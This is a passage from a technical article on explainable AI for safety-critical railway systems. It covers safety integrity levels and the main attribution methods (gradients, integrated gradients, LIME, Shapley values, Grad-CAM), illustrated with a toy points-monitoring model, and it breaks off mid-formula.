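# Explaining AI decisions from image, sensor and tabular data in safety-critical systems

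## What an explanation is for in a safety-critical system

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why a machine-learning model gave the output it gave. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers collect past cases, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit those cases, and the finished model then handles new ones. For images and signals, the usual choice is a neural network. Christoph Molnar points out in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview* that a single prediction from a neural network can involve millions of multiplications, and that no human can follow the whole path from input to output. Engineers can measure how often such a model is right, but they can't tell why it gave a particular output just by inspecting it.

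That matters most in a safety-critical system, meaning one whose failure can kill or injure people, such as a train's brakes or a car's pedestrian detection. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Critical Decision Systems*, Wiggerthale and Reich (2024) use a broader definition that includes threats to financial markets and to a person's chances of a dignified life, but in transport the main concern is bodily harm. They also complain that more work on explanation aims at transparency and ease of use than at making decisions safer.

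The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 defines explainability as the ability of an AI system to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train and signalling manufacturer Alstom, adopts that definition for rail. An "important factor" might be a patch of a photograph, half a second of electric current or a column in a spreadsheet, and these work very differently when used in an explanation.

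### One railway with three models

Imagine a railway that runs three machine-learning models. The railway is invented, though each model has real relatives.

The first is a camera on the front of the train that detects obstacles on the track. Such on-board systems first find the rails and then search for obstacles only within that region, according to the survey *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026). *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes work at Siemens on obstacle detection for a driverless regional train, where the model would take over a job that a human now does by looking out of the window.

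Another model monitors the points, the movable rails at a junction that send a train one way or the other, using the current drawn by the electric motor that moves them. *Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning* (Ci, Di Santi and colleagues, 2025) reports that this current follows the same pattern in three types of machine: a peak as the rail starts to move, a steady stretch while it travels, and another peak as it reaches its final position. An obstacle, friction, a faulty power supply or misaligned parts will distort the pattern, often before the points fail. The model is meant to detect the distortion and give a warning.

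The last model reads a table of maintenance records. Each row is a component, and the columns hold details such as its age, last inspection and past faults. The model ranks which components to inspect first. *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams* (2025) describes a similar model for a metro operator in Portugal. Its explanations are short if-then rules over named quantities. One rule applies when a flow reading exceeds 251, and the framework links an oil leak in a compressor to high flowmeter values.

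### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation covers one output, such as why the camera model reported an obstacle at a given moment on a given stretch of line. A global explanation covers the model's general behaviour, such as which columns tend to push a component up the inspection list. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues illustrate the difference with two existing studies. In the example of a global explanation, a model uses nine features to predict whether a passenger will prefer an express or a local train, and the explanation shows that longer trips push the prediction towards the express. In the example of a local explanation, an image classifier has labelled a picture "train", and a heatmap (a coloured overlay marking the most influential parts of the image) is reddest over the bogie, the wheeled frame under the carriage.

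Both of those are post-hoc explanations, made by applying a separate method to a trained model that nobody can read. The alternative is an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, whose structure serves as the explanation. The Alstom paper argues that interpretable models are the only safe choice for now where lives depend on the explanation.

The distinction between the two is less clear than it seems. *Methods Overview* reserves "entirely interpretable" for the very simplest models, if any model qualifies. An engineer can read any single coefficient in a regression over hundreds of columns and still not understand how the whole model will behave.

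### Faithful or merely convincing

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Suppose a camera model reports an obstacle and the heatmap highlights a fallen branch. This explanation is plausible, but it may not be faithful. The output may have depended on a shadow beside the branch, and the heatmap may highlight the branch only because the method favours objects with sharp edges.

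A trial in which people make better decisions with explanations than without them doesn't show that the explanations are faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) illustrates this with an imaginary explanation tool for a text model. The tool highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would do better at their task because the silly-looking highlights would warn them off the wrong answers. Yet every explanation would be false, because nothing the tool highlighted would have affected the model's output.

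Asking experts whether an explanation looks right does not show that it reflects how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the person who relies on it has no reason to look further. They also warn against accepting makers' claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" without checking them.

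Jacovi and Goldberg wrote about language, but their argument does not depend on the input being text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still treats faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers can test it only through indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and the results can change with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg advise giving up on perfect faithfulness and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular use.

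### Where images, signals and tables part ways

An explanation should refer to meaningful parts of the input, but these can be hard to identify. A single pixel in a photograph means nothing on its own, so explanations often use patches, though even a patch may contain half a rail and half a shadow. Sensor signals are harder still. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (Bouketta, Niar and Ouarnoughi, 2026) describes faults in which every reading is normal and only the sequence is abnormal, as when a bearing slowly degrades, and readings whose meaning depends on circumstances: a hot brake is normal on a descent but suspicious on level track. An explanation that scores readings one at a time won't convey either of these well. In the maintenance table, every column already has a name, but the information in the columns overlaps. An old component has usually had more faults,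 so it isn't obvious how much of a prediction to attribute to "age" and how much to "past faults".

A natural way to find out whether part of an input mattered is to remove it and run the model again, but something has to go in its place. A black rectangle painted over a piece of track looks like a large black object on the line. If part of the points signal is set to zero, the trace describes a motor that stopped halfway, which is itself a fault. In the table, a blank under "last inspection" might mean that nobody ever inspected the component. An average value might be worse, since it can produce a two-year-old component with thirty years of wear.

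A person can usually check the camera system's answer by eye, since anyone can see whether there is a cow on the line. Checking the points signal takes a specialist. Ci and colleagues ran their model on 58,407 movements of 28 machines in a working metro. It classed 178 of them as obstacle or friction, and experts confirmed every one. That result covers only the alarms, so for missed faults they had to use a test bench, where they knew the right answer in advance. Predictions from the table are harder still to check. Nobody can look at a row and see that the component will fail next spring, and if the inspectors repair it, nobody will find out whether it would have failed.

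Even in the cow example, a person looking only at the photograph can check whether the model was right to report an obstacle, but not whether it did so *because of* the cow.

### Who wants one, and when

The developer wants to find mistakes before release, above all shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right answer in the training data but are not a sound reason for it. The certifier wants grounds for believing that good test results will hold in operation. The operator, who may be a driver, a dispatcher or a maintenance engineer, wants to know whether to act on a particular output. The accident investigator wants to work out why the system did what it did.

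Time limits which explanations some of them can use. For video inspection of track at speeds below 160 km/h, Bouketta and colleagues cite a requirement of about 30 frames per second, which leaves roughly 33 milliseconds per frame. A driver cannot study a heatmap in that time. At similar frame rates, explanations of the camera model can help people before or after the journey, but hardly at all during it. A warning about worn points or a list of components to inspect leaves hours or days, so the person who has to act can reasonably read the explanation first.

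### Safe where, and how safe

No system is safe everywhere, so engineers first have to specify the conditions under which it should work, called its operational design domain. Germany's DIN DKE SPEC 99004, published in 2025, covers operational design domains for rail. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give an example from factory inspection, where a model looks for welding defects in images. Experts set the acceptable brightness, allowed the camera angle to vary by 30 degrees either way and let the part shift by up to 5 millimetres. The domain for the obstacle camera would have to address darkness, snow, tunnels and speed. A certifier can learn very little about how the system behaves in fog from a faithful explanation of an output on a clear afternoon.

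A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For rail signalling in Europe, the relevant standard is CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026), drawn up to replace the 2018 edition. One chapter covers how to structure a safety case and what to include. An explanation can contribute to approval only if it is evidence for a particular claim in the safety case.

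The argument also has a target, the safety integrity level (SIL), which grades how reliable a safety function must be. Each level corresponds to a tolerable rate of dangerous failure. The rail figures below give this rate per hour for each function, and the last column converts it into the average time between failures for one function running continuously.

| Safety integrity level | Tolerable hazard rate per hour | One dangerous failure in about |
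|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

On the Copenhagen Metro, door management is at level 3 and the interlocking (the equipment that prevents signals and points from setting up conflicting routes) is at level 4. The Alstom paper describes level 4 as one failure every 100,000 years, which is correct only at the strictest end of that level's range.

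The same paper compares these rates with the 80 to 99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for and concludes that the models fall short. That is hard to dispute as a rough impression, since a camera model that judged 30 frames a second with 99% accuracy would still be wrong on about 1,080 frames every hour. But the two numbers measure different things. Many of those errors would be false alarms, or the next frame would correct them. *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (Short, 2019) describes a subtler mismatch. When engineers show that a system meets its numerical target, they count only random failures, such as a component burning out. They control design errors, including software errors, through the quality of the development process, because nobody has a good way to predict how often such errors will surface. A neural network's mistakes look much more like design errors than random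 failures.

Running a model on the railway and counting its failures would take far too long to show that it is safe. Short tried something like this for existing level 4 signalling. He added up about 710 million equipment-hours, over which he knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure. By assuming that one had happened, he got a cautious upper limit of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour. That took thousands of units and, for the older systems, decades of service. The figure also covers only accidents, which are rarer than unsafe failures because most such failures hurt nobody. A new obstacle detector has no such record, and I think this is why explanations appeal to anyone who has to approve one. They might provide evidence about how the model reaches its outputs long before enough operating hours could be collected.

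### What rail uses AI for today

For now, the question mostly concerns future systems. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that AI in rail is "currently only applied to non-safety critical applications", which they attribute to strict standards and regulations. They give obstacle detection as an example of a task where AI is not used because lives are at stake. They must mean learned models, because they also cite a rule-based expert system in an interlocking called Elektra, and Short found a count of 310 Elektra installations in service in 2016.

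Railways do already use AI for maintenance. Le News' *How Swiss Rail uses AI to find track defects* (2026) reports that Swiss Federal Railways uses diagnostic trains and AI to look for track defects that staff used to look for on foot. So of the three models on the imaginary railway, the points monitor and the inspection list resemble systems already in use, but the camera would not if it could apply the brakes.

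In China, AI does safety work on high-speed railways. An official of the national railway regulator said in August 2026 that AI analysis of video and radar automatically picks out people and objects on the lines, with 56,000 cameras connected and nearly 310,000 valid alarms dealt with by April, according to An Ranran (2026), in *人工智能+铁路应用场景，国家铁路局有新动作*. The official described alarms but did not mention a model with authority over a train or a safety integrity level of its own.

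Some learned models may also be usable in safety-critical systems without being explained. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* describes a proof of concept for the International Union of Railways in which a learned model proposes that the track is clear and a separate checker tests the proposal against rules about gauge, curvature and whether the rails run parallel. Safety then depends only on the checker. This approach suits track because engineers know its geometry in advance, but it is harder to see what the equivalent rules would be for a ranking of worn components.

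Lefebvre Renard and colleagues observe that research on explanation methods concentrates on images and pays less attention to tables and time series, which railways depend on heavily. They give no count of papers to support this. If they are right, the methods are better developed for camera images, which a person can at least look at, than for points signals and maintenance tables, where looking helps much less.

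## How the main methods calculate an explanation

A camera image, a points-motor signal and a row of maintenance records all reach a model as lists of numbers, so some explanation methods work on any of them. Most of these methods produce an attribution, such as a heatmap for an image, which scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. Many methods calculate these scores by removing parts of the input and measuring how the output changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identified 26 such methods and found that each is defined by three choices: how to remove a part, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the results as a score.

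A toy model makes the differences easy to see. Suppose the points monitor used only two readings, both scaled so that a new machine shows 0. Reading *a* is the size of the current peak as the rail starts to move, and reading *b* is the length of the steady stretch that follows. The alarm score is

f(a, b) = 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2ab

Today both readings are 1, so the score is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1. Of that, 0.5 comes from *a* and 0.3 from *b*. The remaining 0.2 is an interaction, which appears only when both readings are high, and the methods differ mostly in how they treat it.

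### Gradients

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one part of the input changes slightly and everything else stays the same. For part i, the score is the partial derivative

∂f/∂xᵢ

In the toy model, the gradient is 0.5 + 0.2*b* for *a* and 0.3 + 0.2*a* for *b*, which gives 0.7 and 0.5 at today's readings. Developers often multiply the gradient by the input's value, which changes nothing here because both values are 1.

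The gradient method needs access to the inside of the model, and the model's output has to vary smoothly enough to have a gradient. It therefore works on neural networks but not on tree ensembles (models that combine many decision trees). It also needs the least computation of the methods, because one backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every part of the input. A larger image takes longer to explain only because the network itself takes longer to run.

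However, a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes in the input. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a model with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if the input were 0. Similarly, when an alarm score has reached its maximum, every reading could have a gradient near zero.

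### Integrated gradients

The solution in the same paper is to start from a baseline, a value put in place of an input part to represent its absence, and to add up the gradients on the way from there to the real input. For an input x and a baseline x′, the score for part i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

where t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. If the baseline is a new machine, (0, 0), the path goes through the points (t, t). The gradient for *a* along the way is 0.5 + 0.2t, which averages 0.6. For *b* it is 0.3 + 0.2t, which averages 0.4.

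The two scores add up to 1, which is the output at today's readings minus the output at the baseline. Integrated gradients scores always add up to this difference, so programmers can use the total to check the calculation. A computer approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points, and if the scores don't add up to the right total, it needs more points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000 because it was so far from linear. The number needed depends more on how the output bends along the path than on how many pixels or columns there are. The method requires the same access to the model as the plain gradient.

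### Removing one part at a time

Some methods need only the ability to feed inputs to the model and read its outputs. The simplest removes a part S and records the change:

e = f(x) − f(x without S)

S is typically a patch of an image, a time window in a signal, or one or more columns in a table (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026, *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*).

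Setting *a* to 0 lowers the toy score from 1 to 0.3, so *a* gets 0.7. Setting *b* to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, so *b* gets 0.5. These add up to 1.2, more than the original score, because setting either reading to 0 also removes the interaction, so the method counts it twice.

Hiding one part of the input at a time can also understate how much each part matters. Suppose a camera model can recognise a person from the head alone or the legs alone. Hiding only one of them doesn't change the model's output, so both get a score of zero.

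The computation required grows with the number of parts because the model runs once for each part and once for the original input. An image divided into 64 patches takes 65 runs, while removing the pixels of a 100 × 100 image one by one takes 10,001.

### Hiding many parts at random

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide a random selection of the image, run the model, and repeat with a new selection. A pixel's score is the average output over the runs in which it was visible:

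score(p) ≈ [1 / (N × E[M])] × Σ f(I ⊙ Mₖ) × Mₖ(p)

Here I is the image, N is the number of random masks and Mₖ is the k-th mask, which is 1 where the image stays visible and 0 where it goes black. I ⊙ Mₖ is the image multiplied by the mask, and E[M] is the average fraction left visible.

If the masks keep each toy reading half the time, the score for *a* is the average of f(1, 0) = 0.5 and f(1, 1) = 1, which is 0.75. For *b* it is 0.65. But a third reading that had no effect would still get 0.45, the average over all four combinations. RISE scores are good for ranking parts, but they don't divide up the output, and a positive score doesn't show that a part contributed anything.

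RISE needs only the model's inputs and outputs. If each pixel can be on or off, an image H pixels high and W pixels wide has 2^(H×W) possible masks, and the more possible masks there are, the more samples a good estimate needs. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore draw masks on a coarse grid and enlarge them smoothly, which also avoids scattered single-pixel changes that can cause large, unwarranted swings in the output. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used 600 masks for images and 1,000 for time series. If the obstacle camera's model took the full 33 milliseconds available per frame, 600 runs in a row would take about 20 seconds.

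### Fitting a simple model nearby

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A complicated model may behave almost linearly close to one input, so LIME approximates it there with a short linear model, which is easy to read.

The program first divides the input into recognisable parts, such as patches of similar pixels. It then makes many altered copies with random parts switched off (greyed out, in an image), runs the model on each and fits a linear model g to the results. Copies that are closer to the original count for more. In symbols, LIME finds the g that minimises

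Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Each z is an altered copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which of the original parts remain in z. D is a distance, Ω is a penalty for using too many parts, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The coefficients of g are the scores.

The user has to choose σ, and this choice can change the coefficients even when the model and input stay the same. With the toy model, only four copies are possible. Without the penalty, fitting all four equally gives coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4. If σ is so small that the copy with both readings removed hardly counts, the coefficients approach 0.7 and 0.5. Values in between are also possible.

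LIME needs no access to the model's internals. Its running time depends on how many altered copies of the input it uses and how long the model takes to process each one. Inputs with more parts generally need more copies. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop, but explaining each prediction from an image network took about 10 minutes.

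"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes two limits of the method. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, no linear model will describe it well there, though the user can measure how well the linear model g fits the altered copies of the input. A list of the input's parts may also be unable to describe what the model responded to. For example, if a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, no list of image patches will explain that.

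### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. For an explanation, the players are the parts of the input. Start with everything at the baseline, switch the parts to their real values one at a time, and note how much the output rises as each one arrives. Then average over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

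The sum runs over every set S of parts that doesn't include part i. Here, d is the total number of parts, |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(S) is the output when only the parts in S have their real values.

If *a* is added first, it raises the toy score from 0 to 0.5. If it is added second, it raises the score from 0.3 to 1, a rise of 0.7. The average rise is 0.6. For *b*, the rises are 0.3 and 0.5, which average 0.4. Each reading therefore gets half of the interaction.

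These scores match those from integrated gradients, but the two methods' results can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with values of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, because the output equals that input. Shapley values give each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

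Calculating exact Shapley values requires only the model's inputs and outputs, but in general it takes 2^d runs of the model, where d is the number of features. A table with 12 columns takes 4,096 runs, which is manageable, but one with 30 takes over a billion. If each pixel of a 100 × 100 image is a feature, adding the pixels one at a time in just one order takes 10,000 runs.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found a shortcut. They showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it drops the penalty and replaces the distance-based weights with

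π(z′) = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)]

where k is the number of parts kept and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts out of d. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or d, which forces the linear model to match the real output exactly at the baseline and at the original input. In the toy model, that fixes the total at 1, and the best fit to the two remaining copies is 0.6 and 0.4.

KernelSHAP saves time by running only a sample of the feature combinations, so its result is an estimate and may vary between calculations. How good the estimate is depends on the sample. For images, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used 25 samples, fewer than the 32 possible combinations of just five patches.

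Supporters of Shapley values often point out that they are unique. Lundberg and Lee listed three reasonable properties, such as the scores adding up to the output, and argued that no other additive attribution has all three. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) replied that this settles very little, because the theorem only covers how to share out v once it has been defined. There are many ways to define v, "the output when only these parts are present", and they give very different scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients, and offers four new sets of conditions that only this method satisfies. The uniqueness results for both methods still leave a railway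 to choose its own baseline.

### Searching for a counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the input for the output to change. Finding one is an optimisation problem:

minimise D(x, c) over all inputs c for which f(c) is the desired output

where x is the real input, c is the altered one and D measures how far apart they are.

Suppose the toy alarm sounds whenever the score is above 0.65. If D is the sum of the changes to the two readings, the answer is to lower *a* from 1 to 0.5 and leave *b* alone. If D is the straight-line distance, the answer is to lower *a* to about 0.64 and *b* to about 0.77. This method needs no baseline, but someone has to decide how to measure distance, including how large a change in one reading counts as equal to a given change in another. They also have to decide which inputs may change, because a maintenance engineer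 can't use an explanation that says the component would have passed if it were ten years younger.

A search needs only the model's inputs and outputs, though gradients speed it up when the model has them. Trying every candidate is infeasible for large inputs, because ten possible values for each of d parts give 10^d candidates. Practical programs therefore take shortcuts and may miss the smallest change.

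### Why the baseline needs its own justification

So far the baseline has been a new machine. If this machine is old and its starting peak has been at 0.5 for years without causing trouble, an engineer who wants to know what is different today should use the baseline (0.5, 0).

The score is 0.25 at the start and 1 after both *a* and *b* change, so the two share a rise of 0.75. If *a* changes first, the score rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and if it changes second, the score rises from 0.65 to 1. These rises of 0.25 and 0.35 average 0.30. For *b*, the rises are 0.40 and 0.50, which average 0.45.

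| Method | Scores for *a* and *b*, baseline (0, 0) | Scores for *a* and *b*, baseline (0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (uses no baseline) | 0.70 and 0.50 | 0.70 and 0.50 |
| Single removal | 0.70 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.30 and 0.45 |
| Shapley values | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.30 and 0.45 |

Changing the baseline reverses the ranking for every method that uses one, although the model and the input stay the same. Both rankings are correct, because the starting peak is the main reason for the alarm when the comparison is with a new machine, and the steady stretch is the main reason when it is with this machine on an ordinary day. An engineer who sees only "main reason: starting peak", without the baseline, could easily inspect the wrong thing.

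A single rule such as "use zero" is hard to apply everywhere because zero means something different in each type of data. In an image it is black, in the points signal it is a stopped motor, and in a table its meaning depends on how the column was coded. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem using a model based on height, weight and gender. Being male gets a score of 0 when the gender column codes male as 0, but a score of −10 in an equivalent model that codes male as 1, even though the two models make identical predictions.

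Using averages as the baseline avoids that problem, but the average of a yes-or-no column is a value that no record contains. Black seems a natural baseline for images, but the method assigns no importance to pixels that already match the baseline, so the explanation can miss parts of a dark obstacle.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the model's output is close to zero and which contains no signal. The second condition is necessary because a picture of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed alteration can score zero for "elephant" and still contain content that would distort the explanation.

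For an alarm, zero may not be the right output to start from. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) argues that when people act on a particular output value, the baseline should let them use that value as the reference. In the toy example, that value would be 0.65, the level at which the alarm sounds. But this doesn't determine the baseline, because (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.3) both produce that output. The first baseline gives *a* all the credit for the remaining 0.35, and the second gives it all to *b*.

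A common alternative is to draw many baselines from real records and average the scores. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) favours the average output as a starting point because a single reference input can be arbitrary, and Chen and colleagues also prefer a set of baselines to just one. Someone still has to choose the records, and the scores could differ depending on whether they come from all the machines on the network, machines of the same type, or this machine last month. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three ways to draw from the records: at random, in keeping with the parts of the input that remain, or according to a causal model. The differences between these methods matter most when columns are correlated, as they usually are in maintenance tables.

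### Inputs the model never met

Removal has another problem, which a well-chosen baseline doesn't necessarily solve. Each altered copy mixes parts of the real input with parts of the baseline, and the mixture may be something that has never existed, even when the input and baseline are both ordinary. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if the visible part of a picture happens to be an oval on a plain background, the model may report a balloon.

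Training does not make a model's outputs sensible for inputs unlike any of the training cases. The model still produces a number for a hybrid input, and the method uses that number to calculate the explanation.

The toy model shows that Shapley values can differ between two models that no test on real data could tell apart. Suppose that on the real railway only friction ever raises the readings, and it always raises both equally, so that *a* = *b* in every record. A second model, g(a, b) = 0.8b + 0.2ab, then gives exactly the same score as f on every record. Yet with a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley values are 0.6 and 0.4 for f, and 0.1 and 0.9 for g. The difference comes entirely from the runs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), inputs that never occur in service.

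Integrated gradients give the same two sets of scores, even though every point on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has *a* = *b* and is therefore realistic. This is because a gradient measures the effect of changing one reading alone, and the two readings never change separately. Sundararajan and Najmi observe that, with a black baseline, integrated gradients use darker versions of the same picture, whereas Shapley values use patchworks of picture and black. The inputs to integrated gradients are therefore less strange, but the same problem remains.

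The explanations are still correct, because f does use *a* more than g does, and in a fault that difference could matter a great deal. If a software error set *a* to 0 while *b* stayed at 1, f would give 0.3 and not trigger the alarm, while g would give 0.8 and trigger it. An engineer studying such faults wants to know how the model responds to impossible combinations, but the same runs may be of little use to someone asking why the alarm went off during normal operation.

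One remedy is to fill the gap with something realistic, generated by a second model from the parts that remain. The explanation then depends on the second model as well, and Chen and colleagues warn that it is difficult to check whether such a model is accurate for every combination of missing parts. Another remedy is to include inputs with missing parts in the training data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on a set of artificial bird pictures that leaves out beaks, wings and other parts during training. This works only if the developer plans for it, because if a railway retrains its model to make it easier to explain, the explanations describe the retrained model, so the railway has to use that model on its trains.

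## Explaining decisions based on camera images

Because single pixels mean little, explanation methods for images score groups of them. LIME uses superpixels, which are patches of similar pixels that usually follow the edges of objects. Other methods use feature maps, grids of numbers inside the network that record how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Concept explanations use properties that people have words for, such as "wheel" or "high-visibility vest". In road research, the group is often a whole object, such as a car or a pedestrian.

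### What to put where the object was

Suppose the obstacle camera reports a person beside the track, and an engineer wants to know what the model would have done without the person. Filling the person's outline with grey removes the face and clothes but leaves a silhouette, which may be what the model recognises. Covering the person with a grey rectangle avoids the silhouette but adds a grey box to the scene. Blurring adds no hard edges, but it keeps the rough shape and colour, so it barely changes a distant person who already looked blurry.

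Inpainting uses a second, generative model to fill in what was probably behind the person, such as ballast and sleepers. It suits some rail tasks very well. For example, replacing a crack with smooth metal in a photograph of a wheel tread (the surface that rolls on the rail) tests whether the defect-detection model would still report a defect if the wheel were sound.

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) used inpainting to erase detected objects, one at a time, from 210 street scenes in Boston and Singapore. This gave 3,062 pairs of images, which they used to measure how far each erasure moved the path predicted by the driving model Alpamayo 1. They chose inpainting over colour fills and blur to keep the edited images realistic. However, their set-up was not entirely natural, because they blanked out every camera except the front one and gave the model a single still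 image.

Some of the averages make sense. Erasing a red traffic light moved the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one. Results for individual scenes are much harder to trust. Alpamayo 1 samples its paths at random, so the researchers ran everything with three random seeds. Only 5.7% of objects kept the same importance rank across all three, and only 39.7% of those in a scene's top three stayed there. In one scene, a tennis racket ranked as the most important object. Panda and colleagues conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object, but random variation between runs could cause much of this instability.

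Object size also makes the ranking harder to interpret. The top-ranked object in a scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, and the second-ranked object 13,932. Large objects are often close and important, but the inpainting model also has to generate more of the image to replace them. Inpainting an empty stretch of road of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from the editing.

Even with perfect editing, removing one object at a time can make important objects look irrelevant, just as hiding only a person's head or only the legs can. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a car waiting to turn left while two other vehicles each force it to stop. If either vehicle is removed, the car still has to stop for the other. The paper instead starts with an empty junction and adds one vehicle at a time. This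 is easy when the planning software reads a list of objects, but with a photograph, someone would first have to erase all the traffic convincingly.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks and doesn't edit the image. These networks slide small pattern detectors across the image, then detect patterns in the results. Early layers respond to edges and later ones to parts of objects. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer because it contains the most meaningful patterns that still have a location in the image.

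The method first works out how much each feature map matters to the class in question:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Here y is the network's score for the class, Aᵏ is the k-th feature map, i and j give the position of a cell in it, and Z is the number of cells. The weight αₖ is the average gradient over the whole map. The heatmap is then the weighted sum of the maps, with negative values set to zero:

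heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ × Aᵏ)

Suppose the class is "person" and there are only two feature maps. One responds to upright shapes and has a weight of 0.6. The other responds to bare ballast and has a weight of −0.4. A cell where the maps have values 1 and 0.5 gets 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. A cell where they have values 0.2 and 1 gets 0.12 − 0.4 = −0.28, which is set to zero.

Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative values because the areas with those values probably belong to other classes, and because the heatmaps located objects less accurately without this step. This is a drawback in safety work, because an engineer who wants to know why the score for "person" was so low needs to see the evidence against a person, which the standard heatmap leaves out.

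Grad-CAM is quick because it needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, but its heatmaps are coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the heatmap had 14 × 14 cells. On a 224 × 224 pixel image, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels. A distant wayside signal fits inside one cell, so the heatmap can't show whether the model responded to the lamp, the post or the board behind them. Software usually smooths the heatmap when enlarging it, which makes it look more precise than it is.

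One remedy, also from Selvaraju and colleagues, is to multiply the heatmap by a detailed picture made with a variant of the gradient method. The result shows fine features such as a cat's stripes. However, they found that these detailed pictures look almost the same whether the class is "cat" or "dog". The fine detail in the result therefore comes from the picture, which depends less on the class than the heatmap does.

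Railways already use local explanations for images. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues mention one example for recognising wayside signals and another for classifying wheel-tread defects. In *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing*, Ahangar, Farhat and colleagues (2026) describe similar work in factories, applying Grad-CAM and other methods to defects in castings and metal surfaces. They judged the heatmaps by whether they matched the physical defects and did not develop numerical measures of explanation quality. A heatmap centred on a crack is some evidence that the model used the crack, but the heatmap's grid is so coarse that the same cell may also contain a reflection and a smear of grease.

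### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation gives a score to every pixel. It starts with the output and works backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the rule, which in slightly different notation is

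Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

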